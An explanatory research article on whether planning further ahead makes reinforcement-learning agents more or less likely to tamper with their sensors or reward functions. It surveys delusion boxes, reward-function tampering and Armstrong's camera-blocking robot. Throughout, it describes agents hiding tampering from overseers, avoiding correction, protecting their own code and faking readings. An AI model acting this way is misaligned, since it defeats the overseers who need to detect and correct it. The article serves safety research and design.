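# Does planning further ahead make an agent more or less likely to tamper with its sensors?

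## Rewards, sensors and how far ahead an agent plans

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system chooses actions to maximize a numerical score called reward. Outside of games, the score usually depends on a sensor. For example, an office-cleaning robot might earn reward whenever its dirt sensor reports a clean floor. It can get that report by cleaning the floor or by putting tape over the sensor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot as its running example and points out that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes might shut its eyes.

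Does a robot that plans further ahead tape over its sensor more often, or less?

The deterrence argument, as one can call it, is that planning further ahead makes an agent less likely to tamper with its sensors. A robot that tapes over its sensor instead of cleaning gets its reward at once. But sooner or later an overseer, a person or system that watches the agent and can correct it, will see the dirty floor and the tape, and will penalize the robot or switch it off. A robot that plans only a minute ahead doesn't take this into account, but one that plans a week ahead does, so cleaning is its better plan.

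According to the concealment argument, the same week of planning has the opposite effect, because it gives the robot time to prepare to hide its tampering. The robot could clean only the corridor that the overseer uses, or take the tape off on inspection days. These steps take effort and bring no reward by themselves, so only a far-sighted robot would ever take them. On this view, a robot that plans further ahead gives up crude tampering, which brings reward immediately but which the overseer later detects. Instead, it first does the work needed to prevent or delay detection, and then tampers.

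Both arguments assume that the robot predicts the overseer's reaction. They differ on whether the robot can hide the tape and whether doing so is easier than cleaning. Amodei and colleagues had already made a point in support of each side. They suggested that an agent that plans with a model could receive negative reward for planning to replace its reward function, before it does so. They also expected reward hacking, which means getting high reward in ways the designer didn't intend, to get worse in agents that act over longer timescales. In *MONA*, a paper on a training method of the same name, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take the pessimistic view that longer tasks make oversight harder, partly because they let the agent tamper with the tools of oversight.

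### Return and discounting

An agent is whatever does the choosing, here the robot's control program. At each time step the world is in some state, which covers everything that matters for what happens next: where the robot stands, where the dirt lies, whether there is tape on the sensor. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Its policy is the rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. What a reinforcement learning agent maximizes is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

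G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and one with γ near 1 gives future rewards more weight.

To illustrate the deterrence argument, suppose that using tape earns the robot 10 immediately but brings a penalty of 20 when the tape is discovered three steps later, while honest cleaning earns 3. With γ = 0.5, the tape is worth 10 − 0.125 × 20 = 7.5, so the robot uses it. With γ = 0.9, the tape is worth 10 − 0.729 × 20 = −4.58, so the robot cleans.

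More patience can make an agent either more or less likely to tamper. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between 10 now and a path that yields 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. The example isn't about sensors, but the path's three rewards could represent a step of preparation, a period of false reward and a penalty. On that reading, only a moderately patient agent would tamper, and raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 would lead it to start.

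Agents choose actions in two different ways. A model-based agent uses a model to predict the next state and reward for any action it might take. It simulates possible courses of action, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and takes the first step of the best one. A trial-and-error learner acts, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its estimate of the action's value or its probability of repeating the action. It then uses these stored results to choose later actions, without simulating what will happen.

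A trial-and-error learner can be far-sighted, because its estimates include later rewards, but only about consequences it has already met in training. It can also start tampering without any planning. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a widely used trial-and-error method, on a reward for relieving needs that they could relieve by themselves. In both of the paper's tasks, the agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. Solving the task was optimal at every setting the researchers checked, so an agent that had worked out the best course exactly would have solved it.

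### Where an agent can interfere

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the path from the world to the reward into parts. A sensor turns the state of the world into data. An implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, turns the data into a number. The user may also have a channel for updating that program.

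Sensor tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call "RF-input tampering" (RF stands for reward function), happens at the first of these points. Formally, the data are O(S; Θ), where S is the state and Θ describes how the sensor relates the state to its readings. The agent tampers when it pushes Θ outside the range the designer intended. The definition allows a range because some changes to Θ are acceptable, such as when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. Propping a photograph in front of a camera counts as tampering even though the camera still works, because it breaks the link between the readings and the facts that matter for the task. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the "delusion box", an imagined device that gives an agent control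 over everything its reward function observes.

In reward function tampering, an agent changes the rule that turns data into reward, rather than the data themselves. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. Two floor tiles hold the function's parameters, and standing on a tile flips its parameter between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes the reward it observes sets both parameters to +1 and delivers both rocks and diamonds. Interfering with the user's corrections is also reward function tampering, because it too results in a function other than the intended one.

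Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *REALab* that changing the reward function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, provided that the observed feedback is the same. Their platform is a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. Moving one block corrupts the value temporarily, while moving the other corrupts it permanently. For an agent that plans ahead, how long the corruption lasts may well matter more than where it occurs, since lasting corruption increases the agent's reward at every later step.

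The distinction does matter for deterrence, though. Everitt and colleagues observe that a reward function with access to the agent's whole history could in principle withhold reward for sensor tampering, but that it cannot penalize the agent after a new function has replaced the original. A robot that rewrites its reward function may therefore delete the penalty for tampering, which would still apply if it had only taped its sensor.

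Both kinds of tampering differ from exploiting a badly written reward. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, so it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again. Its sensor is accurate and its reward function is unchanged, but the designer rewarded the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists around 60 such behaviors, including a boat in a racing game that kept circling to hit the same green blocks for points. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) classifies reward gaming and reward tampering as two types of reward hacking.

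The distinction between gaming and tampering is not always clear. The 2021 paper excludes gaming from reward tampering in its introduction but later describes sensor tampering as a special kind of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object so that a human judge thought it had grasped the object. They attribute this to a flawed reward learned from human feedback, but one could equally call it sensor tampering, since the hand interfered with the view the judge relied on.

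"Wireheading" is an older, looser term. It goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes and neglected food. Everitt and colleagues use it mainly for interference with the reward function or its output. Amodei and colleagues apply it to a board-game program that tampers with the sensor counting its score. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized agents, uses it for control over the "reward signal and/or sensors". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for tampering with the measurement process and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. A result about wireheading may therefore concern rewards or sensors, and readers have to check what the agent tampered with.

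Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but that has since changed. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites a series of papers on agents that disable checks in software, leak the answers or falsify intermediate metrics. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) still uses the division into function and input, and classes both a falsified report and a hidden observation as tampering with the input.

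### Five meanings of foresight

"Plans further ahead" can mean at least five things, and the answer to the question may differ for each of them.

The simplest measure of how far ahead an agent plans is planning depth, the number of future steps whose consequences count when it chooses its present action. The agent has no information about what happens past that depth. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves this with a world in which two actions each lead through k steps without reward and differ only at the next step. An agent that searches k steps ahead rates them as equal and can end up with nothing, however large the reward it misses. Similarly, if an overseer would discover tampering only at step k + 1, the agent cannot tell a plan that ends in discovery from one that does not. Extra depth stops mattering once the agent can see far enough ahead to act optimally. *Bridging RL Theory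 and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines the smallest number of steps needed for this as the task's effective planning window. Below that number, each added step may reveal the gain from tampering, the penalty or a way around the penalty, in an order that depends on the task. The simplest test case is a grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice where it should score once.

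The discount factor is separate from how far ahead an agent searches. An agent may search fifty steps ahead and still give almost no weight to later rewards and penalties. With γ = 0.5, a penalty of 20 that falls ten steps after the present reward weighs only about 0.02, so the agent tampers even though it correctly predicts that it will be detected.

The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards training takes into account when it adjusts an action. An agent trained with a short horizon may still carry out much longer plans. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn to predict one next token and yet write coherent paragraphs. In their method, training uses only the immediate reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, as long as each step makes sense to the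 overseer. It loses the incentive for multi-step reward hacks, which are undesired strategies that earn high reward only through several steps taken together. Concealed tampering is a hack of this kind, but the incentive for crude tampering can remain if a single action is enough.

Kumar and colleagues describe something close to this split in an apple-collecting task. An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks that stored its reward, carried them off and ignored the apples. Another agent maximized a supervisor's rating of each action, one step at a time. It gathered apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked the block up. The two agents received different kinds of feedback, so the horizon is not the only difference between them, but the pattern is the one Farquhar and colleagues would predict.

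Foresight can also mean how much of the world the agent's model covers. In their shorter article on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues say that if the trained model can predict the effect of tampering, the agent can learn that tampering brings more reward. A robot whose model contains floors and dirt but no sensor may search a thousand steps ahead and never find the option of taping over its sensor. If the model includes the sensor but not the overseer, it predicts the gain from tampering without the penalty, which is about the worst combination. If the model also includes the overseer, it predicts the penalty too, but with enough detail about where the overseer looks, the agent can find a way to avoid that penalty.

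The last meaning of planning further ahead is predicting changes to oneself. Everitt and colleagues return to the rocks and diamonds with two agents that both judge the future by their current reward function, which wrongly favors rocks. One agent takes into account that visiting the user would change its later behavior, so it avoids the user, protects the mistaken function and keeps gathering rocks. The other chooses each action as if its current function would govern all its later ones, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Both agents can search equally deep and discount future rewards equally little, but only the one that predicts its own future more accurately interferes.

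## Whether plans are scored by sensor readings or by the state of the world

An agent that predicts what will happen if it tapes over its sensor still has to decide how good that outcome is. A sensor-scored agent ranks plans by the reward its sensor will report, while a world-scored agent ranks them by the state the world will be in, judged by the goal the agent has now. If a plan ends with a dirty floor and a reading of "clean", a sensor-scored cleaning robot gives it full marks and a world-scored one gives it none, even if both predict the same events equally far ahead.

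### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that score plans by what they observe. They imagined a device, the delusion box, that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run on the incoming observation. The program can leave the observation unchanged, which is the box's initial setting, or replace it with anything. The agent faces no penalty for using the box, and nothing else in the world can detect which program is running, so no overseer can react to it.

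Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight, and takes the action with the best expected future. No real computer could run AIXI, but it plans perfectly, so poor planning can't explain why it uses the box. Ring and Orseau gave this planner four different things to maximize.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 over a fixed number of future steps. The reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to report 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing and, if it does exist, would receive a reward of r̄ per step without using it. Trying to use the box then gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), assuming that a world without a box would give the maximum reward.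 The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may also use it at lower probabilities. If r̄ is 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83.

The goal-seeking agent gets one point, once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that point. The box can display the matching observations directly. If using the box takes two steps and the real work takes five, the agent uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 8. The agent needs less evidence that the box exists when the real work takes longer.

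The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for every observation it predicts correctly. The world is complicated and causes errors, so the agent has the box show something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts that.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. Its score depends on how many possible worlds its observations rule out, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that this argument assumes the box can't generate random observations, which would be as unpredictable as anything in the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence. This design doesn't help much with ordinary tasks such as cleaning a floor, because an agent that seeks knowledge has no particular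 reason to do them.

These agents risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's own code inside the world, where the world can read and overwrite it. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only possible replacement code is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0. A reinforcement-learning agent with intact code sets the box to 1 and gets the full reward, while one with altered code gets nothing. The reinforcement-learning agent's reward therefore equals the survival agent's score, so the same plan is best for both, whatever the reinforcement-learning agent's original task was.

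Running the box takes no planning, so this agent uses all its foresight to protect its code. It can do this well because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can keep its other observations accurate. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also come to resemble survival agents, but they have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they can't see danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then switch on the box. In the concealment argument, the agent also prepares before it tampers. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, but it doesn't become a mere survival agent, because it gains nothing from staying intact unless it also learns.

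Ring and Orseau show the exact match with a survival agent only in the special case of two possible programs. They expect it to hold more widely, but they present most of their results as arguments rather than theorems.

### How a longer plan changes the sum

The threshold 1/(2 − r̄) doesn't depend on the length of the plan. When the box is free, an agent that looks one step ahead uses it as readily as one that looks a thousand steps ahead. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* proves a similar result for discounting. If a tampering action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most r < 1, then tampering is better by at least 1 − r at every discount factor. In the paper's experiment, the language model Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries and received the grade as its reward. The reward rose to about 0.95 while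 accuracy stayed near 0.05. Giving itself a high grade took a single step, so the model needed no foresight.

Depth begins to matter when tampering has a price. Suppose that reaching the box costs 3 units of reward at the start, that honest work earns 0.8 per step on average, and that the box pays 1 per step. Over n steps, tampering earns n − 3 and honest work earns 0.8n. Tampering is better when

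n − 3 > 0.8n, which means n > 15.

An agent that plans 10 steps ahead expects a reward of 7 from the box and 8 from honest work, so it chooses honest work. At 15 steps, it expects 12 from either plan. At 100 steps, it expects 97 from the box and 80 from honest work, so it chooses the box. An agent that discounts future rewards instead of planning to a fixed depth switches from honest work to the box at a discount factor of γ = 14/15, or about 0.93.

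The threshold is the reward lost in reaching the box divided by the reward the box adds per step. The box adds less for an agent that is better at its job, so that agent has a higher threshold. If honest work earned 0.95 per step, the agent would tamper only when planning more than 60 steps ahead. But the threshold is finite whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so without an overseer, a sensor-scored agent facing a box like this one always tampers if it plans far enough ahead.

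That conclusion assumes that the box gives reward at every step of the plan. The need-relieving agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* could earn at most 0.75 reward per episode by relieving their needs, however often they used the action that reset those needs to zero. They left their tasks unsolved, although the best plan was to use the reset once or twice and then solve the task. When the reward from tampering is capped, planning further ahead favors solving the task.

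In a task where they had to fetch a key and unlock a door, the trained agents succeeded in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They succeeded in every run when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01.

### Scoring the world instead

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference between the two kinds of scoring into a formula. A principal, the person or program the agent works for, looks at the state s and gives it a true reward, u*(s). The agent doesn't receive this number. It receives

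r = d(u*(s)),

where d is a distortion that depends on the state. When the sensor works, d leaves the number unchanged. When the agent has rigged the sensor, d might turn every number into 1. In their running example, a chess judge awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an agent that has modified its sensor sees 1 however the game ends. The distortion belongs to the state because the sensor is itself part of the world.

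For each action a, the two kinds of agent compute different values:

sensor-scored: Σ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

world-scored: Σ P(s | a) u(s)

The observed reward r doesn't appear in the world-scored sum, so an agent scored this way gains nothing by raising it. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers pleasant illusions to anyone who enters and gives up on the real world. Of the two agents, only the sensor-scored one would enter.

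But the state includes the sensor, so a badly chosen utility function u could still reward distorting it. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that depends only on the state but always equals what the rigged sensor would report. An agent with that utility function rigs its sensor. Scoring plans by the state of the world removes the incentive only if u ignores the distortion, or nearly ignores it. If rigging the sensor can change u by at most a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε by doing so.

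A real agent can't look up the state of the world. In Hibbard (2012), *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the learned model, and z is one possible sequence of hidden states. The agent weights each sequence by how likely it is given the history.

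One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch. The switch stays put for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its latest guess matches the switch. It observes the switch through a sensor, which it can also set to show anything. With an accurate sensor, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. The agent therefore leaves the sensor alone, because if it kept overwriting the readings, it would have to guess blindly and would average 0.5.

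In the other example, the agent has to infer a hidden variable from two it can observe. The three variables follow a regular pattern that has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. An agent that faked its readings could use what it had seen earlier, but that information would become less reliable with every step.

In both examples, faking a reading doesn't change the present score. It lowers the score only later, when the switch has moved and the agent doesn't know where it is. A planner that looks one step ahead is therefore indifferent to faking. Looking further ahead gives it a reason to keep the sensor accurate, because it then counts the later loss, which comes to 0.375 per step over a long plan.

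The same calculation that leads a sensor-scored agent to tamper can lead a world-scored agent to maintain its equipment. Suppose a smeared lens makes a robot miss dirt, so that it cleans 0.2 units less per step, and wiping the lens takes time in which it could have cleaned 3 units. A world-scored robot wipes the lens if it plans more than 15 steps ahead. Taping over the lens takes effort, blinds the robot and cleans nothing, so as long as nobody else acts on the readings, it isn't worthwhile however far ahead the robot plans.

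Hibbard notes an exception in a world without chance, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking and so has no reason to protect its sensors. It has no reason to fake their readings either.

The need for information can also keep a sensor-scored agent from tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent may blind itself by faking them. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent can fake that sensor's readings and still see. For example, an office robot that steers by camera and earns reward from a separate dirt sensor could fake the dirt readings and still see where it is going.

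Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares his design with his own reasons for not becoming addicted to methamphetamine. He foresees that the drug would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife and others close to him. He values those things now, so he refuses. Foresight protects him only because he judges the future by his present values. Someone who judged the future by how good it would feel, and could count on a steady supply of the drug, might make the same prediction and take it.

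The comparison is imperfect. Some people foresee addiction and take the drug anyway, so people don't always judge plans by the state of the world. The drug also changes what a person wants, which is closer to rewriting a reward function than to faking a sensor reading. Hibbard (2012) separately proves that, under certain assumptions, agents won't rewrite their own utility functions. Another of his examples fits sensors better. When his dogs are out of sight, he relies on his mental model to judge that they are resting happily in the kitchen. If he watches a film, he knows it is fiction, so it doesn't change what he believes about the real world.

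### Designs for agents that can fake their inputs

Everitt and colleagues analyze two designs meant to prevent sensor tampering, using a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles near it, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

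One design is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input. In the grid, the function could give reward only if the agent moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops, which delivers the real diamond. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a designer who already knows the right policy could usually just program it. A useful reward function would have to distinguish success from failure without prescribing each step, which is harder when the agent can influence the evidence.

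The other design, which they credit to Hibbard, bases reward on the agent's beliefs. A model-based agent keeps a running summary of its past observations to predict future ones. In the grid, the fake diamonds can come off again, so the agent must keep track of the real diamonds to predict its later observations. A reward function that reads the summary can then count the real diamonds.

This works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), and the old reward function would reward the opposite behavior. An agent that foresees the retraining may try to prevent it, as it may with corrections to its reward function, but an agent that plans as if nothing will change has no incentive to interfere.

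Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning for cases in which nobody can write down the right utility function. The agent assigns a probability to each of many candidate functions and treats reward as evidence about which one is correct. They prove that this alone doesn't help, because an agent that can tamper with the evidence values actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does.

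In their chess example, the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude from the reading that losing is good. It therefore expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from staying in the neutral position, so it chooses to lose.

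To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to what they call consistency-preserving actions. For each state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward its sensor will report and the reward its candidate utility functions imply. It may take the action only if the two predictions give every possible reward the same probability. In the chess example, a rigged sensor would report 1 with certainty, but the candidates imply only a one-third chance of 1, so the agent is not allowed to rig it. With an unrigged sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

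The toy model used to test the idea had 20 states, some with working sensors and some with distorted ones. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the consistency rule limited the other agent to states with working sensors.

Everitt and Hutter prove that the restricted agent gains nothing by tampering, but they concede that it could still tamper without any incentive. They analyze only one action followed by one reward, so their proof doesn't show what the agent would do with a longer plan, in which early actions could change the predictions that the consistency rule compares later.

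### What world-scoring takes for granted

A world-scored agent still learns about the world through its sensors. It can reject a plan to tape over its dirt sensor if its model predicts that the floor will be dirty despite the clean reading. But in ordinary training, clean floors and clean readings nearly always occur together, so a model that doesn't distinguish them may predict the readings as well as one that does. An agent that computes its utility from such a model is sensor-scored in practice, even if its designers intended it to be world-scored.

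Hibbard's agents learn the difference because they use the delusion box during training. When the agent in the switch example stops overwriting its sensor after a step or two, the sensor returns to its earlier reading, so something other than the sensor must have kept that value. A robot that has never covered its sensor lacks this evidence, and its model may leave the sensor out. Everitt and colleagues observe more generally that an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than its history of actions and observations. The agent therefore can't tell whether its task is done if that history contains no evidence either way.

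Hibbard accepts that his design needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. That is true of large errors, but a model that is accurate in most respects can still be wrong about whether the floor under a taped sensor is dirty, and ordinary work might never expose the mistake. Planning further ahead doesn't correct such an error. It may make things worse, because a longer search has more chances to find a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong.

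Designers also have to specify the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard suggests that they supply a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", for the agent to match to parts of its model. The description may match nothing or several things. Everitt and Hutter call specifying utility by hand the main drawback of the approach. Goals such as making people happy are vague, and designers may not be able to interpret a neural network's internal states well enough to define utility in terms of them.

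The theory is also incomplete, because Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof that a broad class of agents will avoid the box. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appears to be the first work to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for AIXI-like agents and to derive optimal policies from them.

Even an agent with an accurate model and a utility function that ignores the sensor can have a reason to fake readings if people act on them. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep one particular floor spotless, and its overseer sends it to another building whenever the sensor reports that the floor is clean. A false report of dirt would let the robot stay. The robot benefits only from the overseer's response to the reading, so it will find this plan only if it looks far enough ahead to predict that response.

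## Search depth in the box-and-camera world

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a small world in which a robot can get more reward by controlling what its overseer sees. The robot moves around a grid and pushes blocks, and one corner of the grid is a hole. Its designers want exactly one block in the hole. A camera points along the row that ends at the hole, and a simple program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block going in. But a block in that row hides the hole from the camera, so the robot can then push in more blocks without being switched off.

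A small flaw in the reward makes the extra blocks worth having. The robot earns 1 if there is a block in the hole at the end, but each block has only a 0.99 chance of counting. One block therefore earns 0.99 on average, and two earn 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999. Each move subtracts a tiny amount from the robot's reward.

The writer Gwern programmed this world in *DQN agent in toy control problem* as a grid with five rows, seven columns and six blocks. The robot starts in the top right corner and the hole is in the bottom right corner. The nearest block is directly below the robot, so the robot can push it into the hole by moving down three times.

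Getting two blocks into the hole takes more moves. The robot can push the nearest block down two squares, step left, push another block down into the bottom row, where it hides the hole from the camera, then step back and push the first block in. That takes seven moves. In four more, the robot can walk around behind the block that hid the hole and push it in too. The camera shows this last push, but by then both blocks are in.

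With Armstrong's rewards, the second block adds only 0.0099 on average and takes eight extra moves, so the plan is worthwhile only if the penalty per move is less than about 0.0012. The robot therefore has very little incentive to block the camera, but a planner that maximizes reward will act on even a small advantage if it can find it.

The robot's reward depends on the blocks, and the camera only determines how long the robot can keep earning it, so the camera isn't a reward sensor in the usual sense. Blocking it is still a clear case of concealed tampering. The block in the bottom row brings no reward by itself, and the robot puts it there only because of what the overseer would otherwise do. A world-scored robot would do the same if its goal favored more blocks.

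### What one more step of planning adds

Armstrong later programmed a simplified version of the world and reported in *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017) how the robot behaves at different planning depths. This version has so few states that a program can store a value for every action in every state. This value is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible.

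The program fills in the table by value iteration. It starts with every value at 0 and then repeats one update:

V_k(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + V_{k−1}(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. After k updates, V_k(s) is the most reward the robot can collect from state s in k steps.

Suppose a block in the hole earns a reward of 1 and each move subtracts 0.01. After one update, a state has a value of 0.99 if the robot can push a block into the hole on its next move, and −0.01 otherwise. After two updates, a state two moves from success has a value of 0.98, because the best move subtracts 0.01 and leads to a state with a value of 0.99. With each further update, the reward affects states one move further away.

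A robot that acts on the table after k updates makes the same choices as one that searches every sequence of k moves and takes the first move of the best sequence. A reward k + 1 moves away doesn't affect either robot's choice, as in the world that *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* uses for its proof.

Armstrong listed the depths at which the robot's behavior or its table changed in an interesting way:

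| Planning depth | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot moves at random |
| 3 | It crashes itself efficiently |
| 6 | It pushes one block into the hole, and the camera has it switched off |
| 17 | It blocks the camera and pushes in two blocks |
| 18 | It carries out the same plan efficiently |
| 20 | It blocks the camera and pushes in all the blocks |
| 32 | The table has the correct values for that plan |
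| 45 | The whole table is correct, and the robot acts optimally from any starting position |

At depth 0, every value in the table is 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer one move to another. At depth 3, it can foresee the penalty for moving but not the reward for delivering a block, so the best plan it can find is to crash, which ends the penalties. At this depth, the robot doesn't tamper or deliver blocks.

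At a search depth of 6, the robot does what its designers wanted, and Armstrong lists no change until depth 17. An engineer who tested the robot at depth 10 would see it deliver one block and get switched off, and might conclude that both the robot and the camera worked. At depth 17, the robot blocks the camera, even though its goal, the camera and the rules haven't changed.

The robot switches to blocking the camera once its search is deep enough to include both the blocking and the second delivery that follows. A slightly shallower search can show that a block in the bottom row would hide the hole, and it may include the first delivery after that. But the robot could deliver a single block sooner by leaving the camera alone, so that remains the better plan at this depth.

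At depth 20, the robot adopts the plan to push in all the blocks, but the table doesn't have the correct values for that plan until depth 32, so the plan is probably about 32 moves long. The robot can start it at depth 20 because it consults the table again after every move and so sees further into the plan as it goes. An agent can therefore begin a plan considerably longer than its planning depth, as long as the early part already looks worthwhile.

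An agent can also discover the tampering by trial and error. Gwern's layout has too many possible states for a table (about 5 × 10¹⁶ by Gwern's count), so Gwern trained a neural network instead, and lowered the chance that a block earns its reward from 0.99 to 0.8 to speed up learning. Within 3,000 actions, the network seemed to learn to push a block into the hole. By 30,000, it seemed to have learned to tamper by pushing a block into the bottom row first, though Gwern cautioned that it was hard to tell what the network was doing. If that reading is right, the network needed about ten times as much experience to find the tampering as to find the honest solution, whereas a planner that already knows the rules needs more search depth.

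### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues turned Armstrong's idea into an experiment called Camera Dropbox. The grid is 4 by 4, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row looks along the row toward the hole. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 steps. The agent and the boxes start in random positions, but no box starts at the edge, and both boxes can always reach the hole.

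The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes in and loses 0.01 at each step. The researchers expressed what its designers intended as a second reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each one after that. The agent never receives this second reward.

The researchers computed the agent's behavior by value iteration and varied the number of updates, M, from 1 to 50. They call M the optimization horizon because their paper proposes a training method that shortens it. In this version of the experiment, M is also the planning depth, since the agent acts on the table of values produced by M updates.

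These rewards favor tampering whenever the agent has time to block the camera and push in both boxes. A plan that delivers both boxes within the episode earns at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, while a plan that delivers one box can't earn more than 0.99. Search depth only determines whether the agent finds the two-box plan.

The switch from honest behavior to tampering can therefore be abrupt. Suppose that from some starting position the agent needs 6 steps to deliver one box and 17 to block the camera and deliver both, the same numbers as the depths in Armstrong's program. The honest plan is worth 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If the agent looks 16 steps ahead, the tampering plan includes only one delivery and is worth 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so the agent chooses the honest plan. If it looks 17 steps ahead, the tampering plan includes both deliveries and is worth 2 − 0.17 = 1.83, so the agent tampers.

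When an agent had to give up 3 units of reward to reach a delusion box, it needed a long plan to make up the loss. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera loses only a few hundredths of a unit, so the loss hardly matters. A shallow planner leaves the camera unblocked because it doesn't search far enough ahead to reach the second box.

Farquhar and colleagues classified the agent's behavior as failure (no box), intended behavior (one box) or tampering (two boxes), and recorded how often each occurred at each search depth. In the main version, they gave the agent guidance, because an agent that looks only one step ahead would otherwise have no basis for choosing a direction. They computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box, then added to the agent's reward for each action an estimate of how well that policy would do afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't bring the one-box policy closer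 to its goal, so the guidance doesn't favor blocking it.

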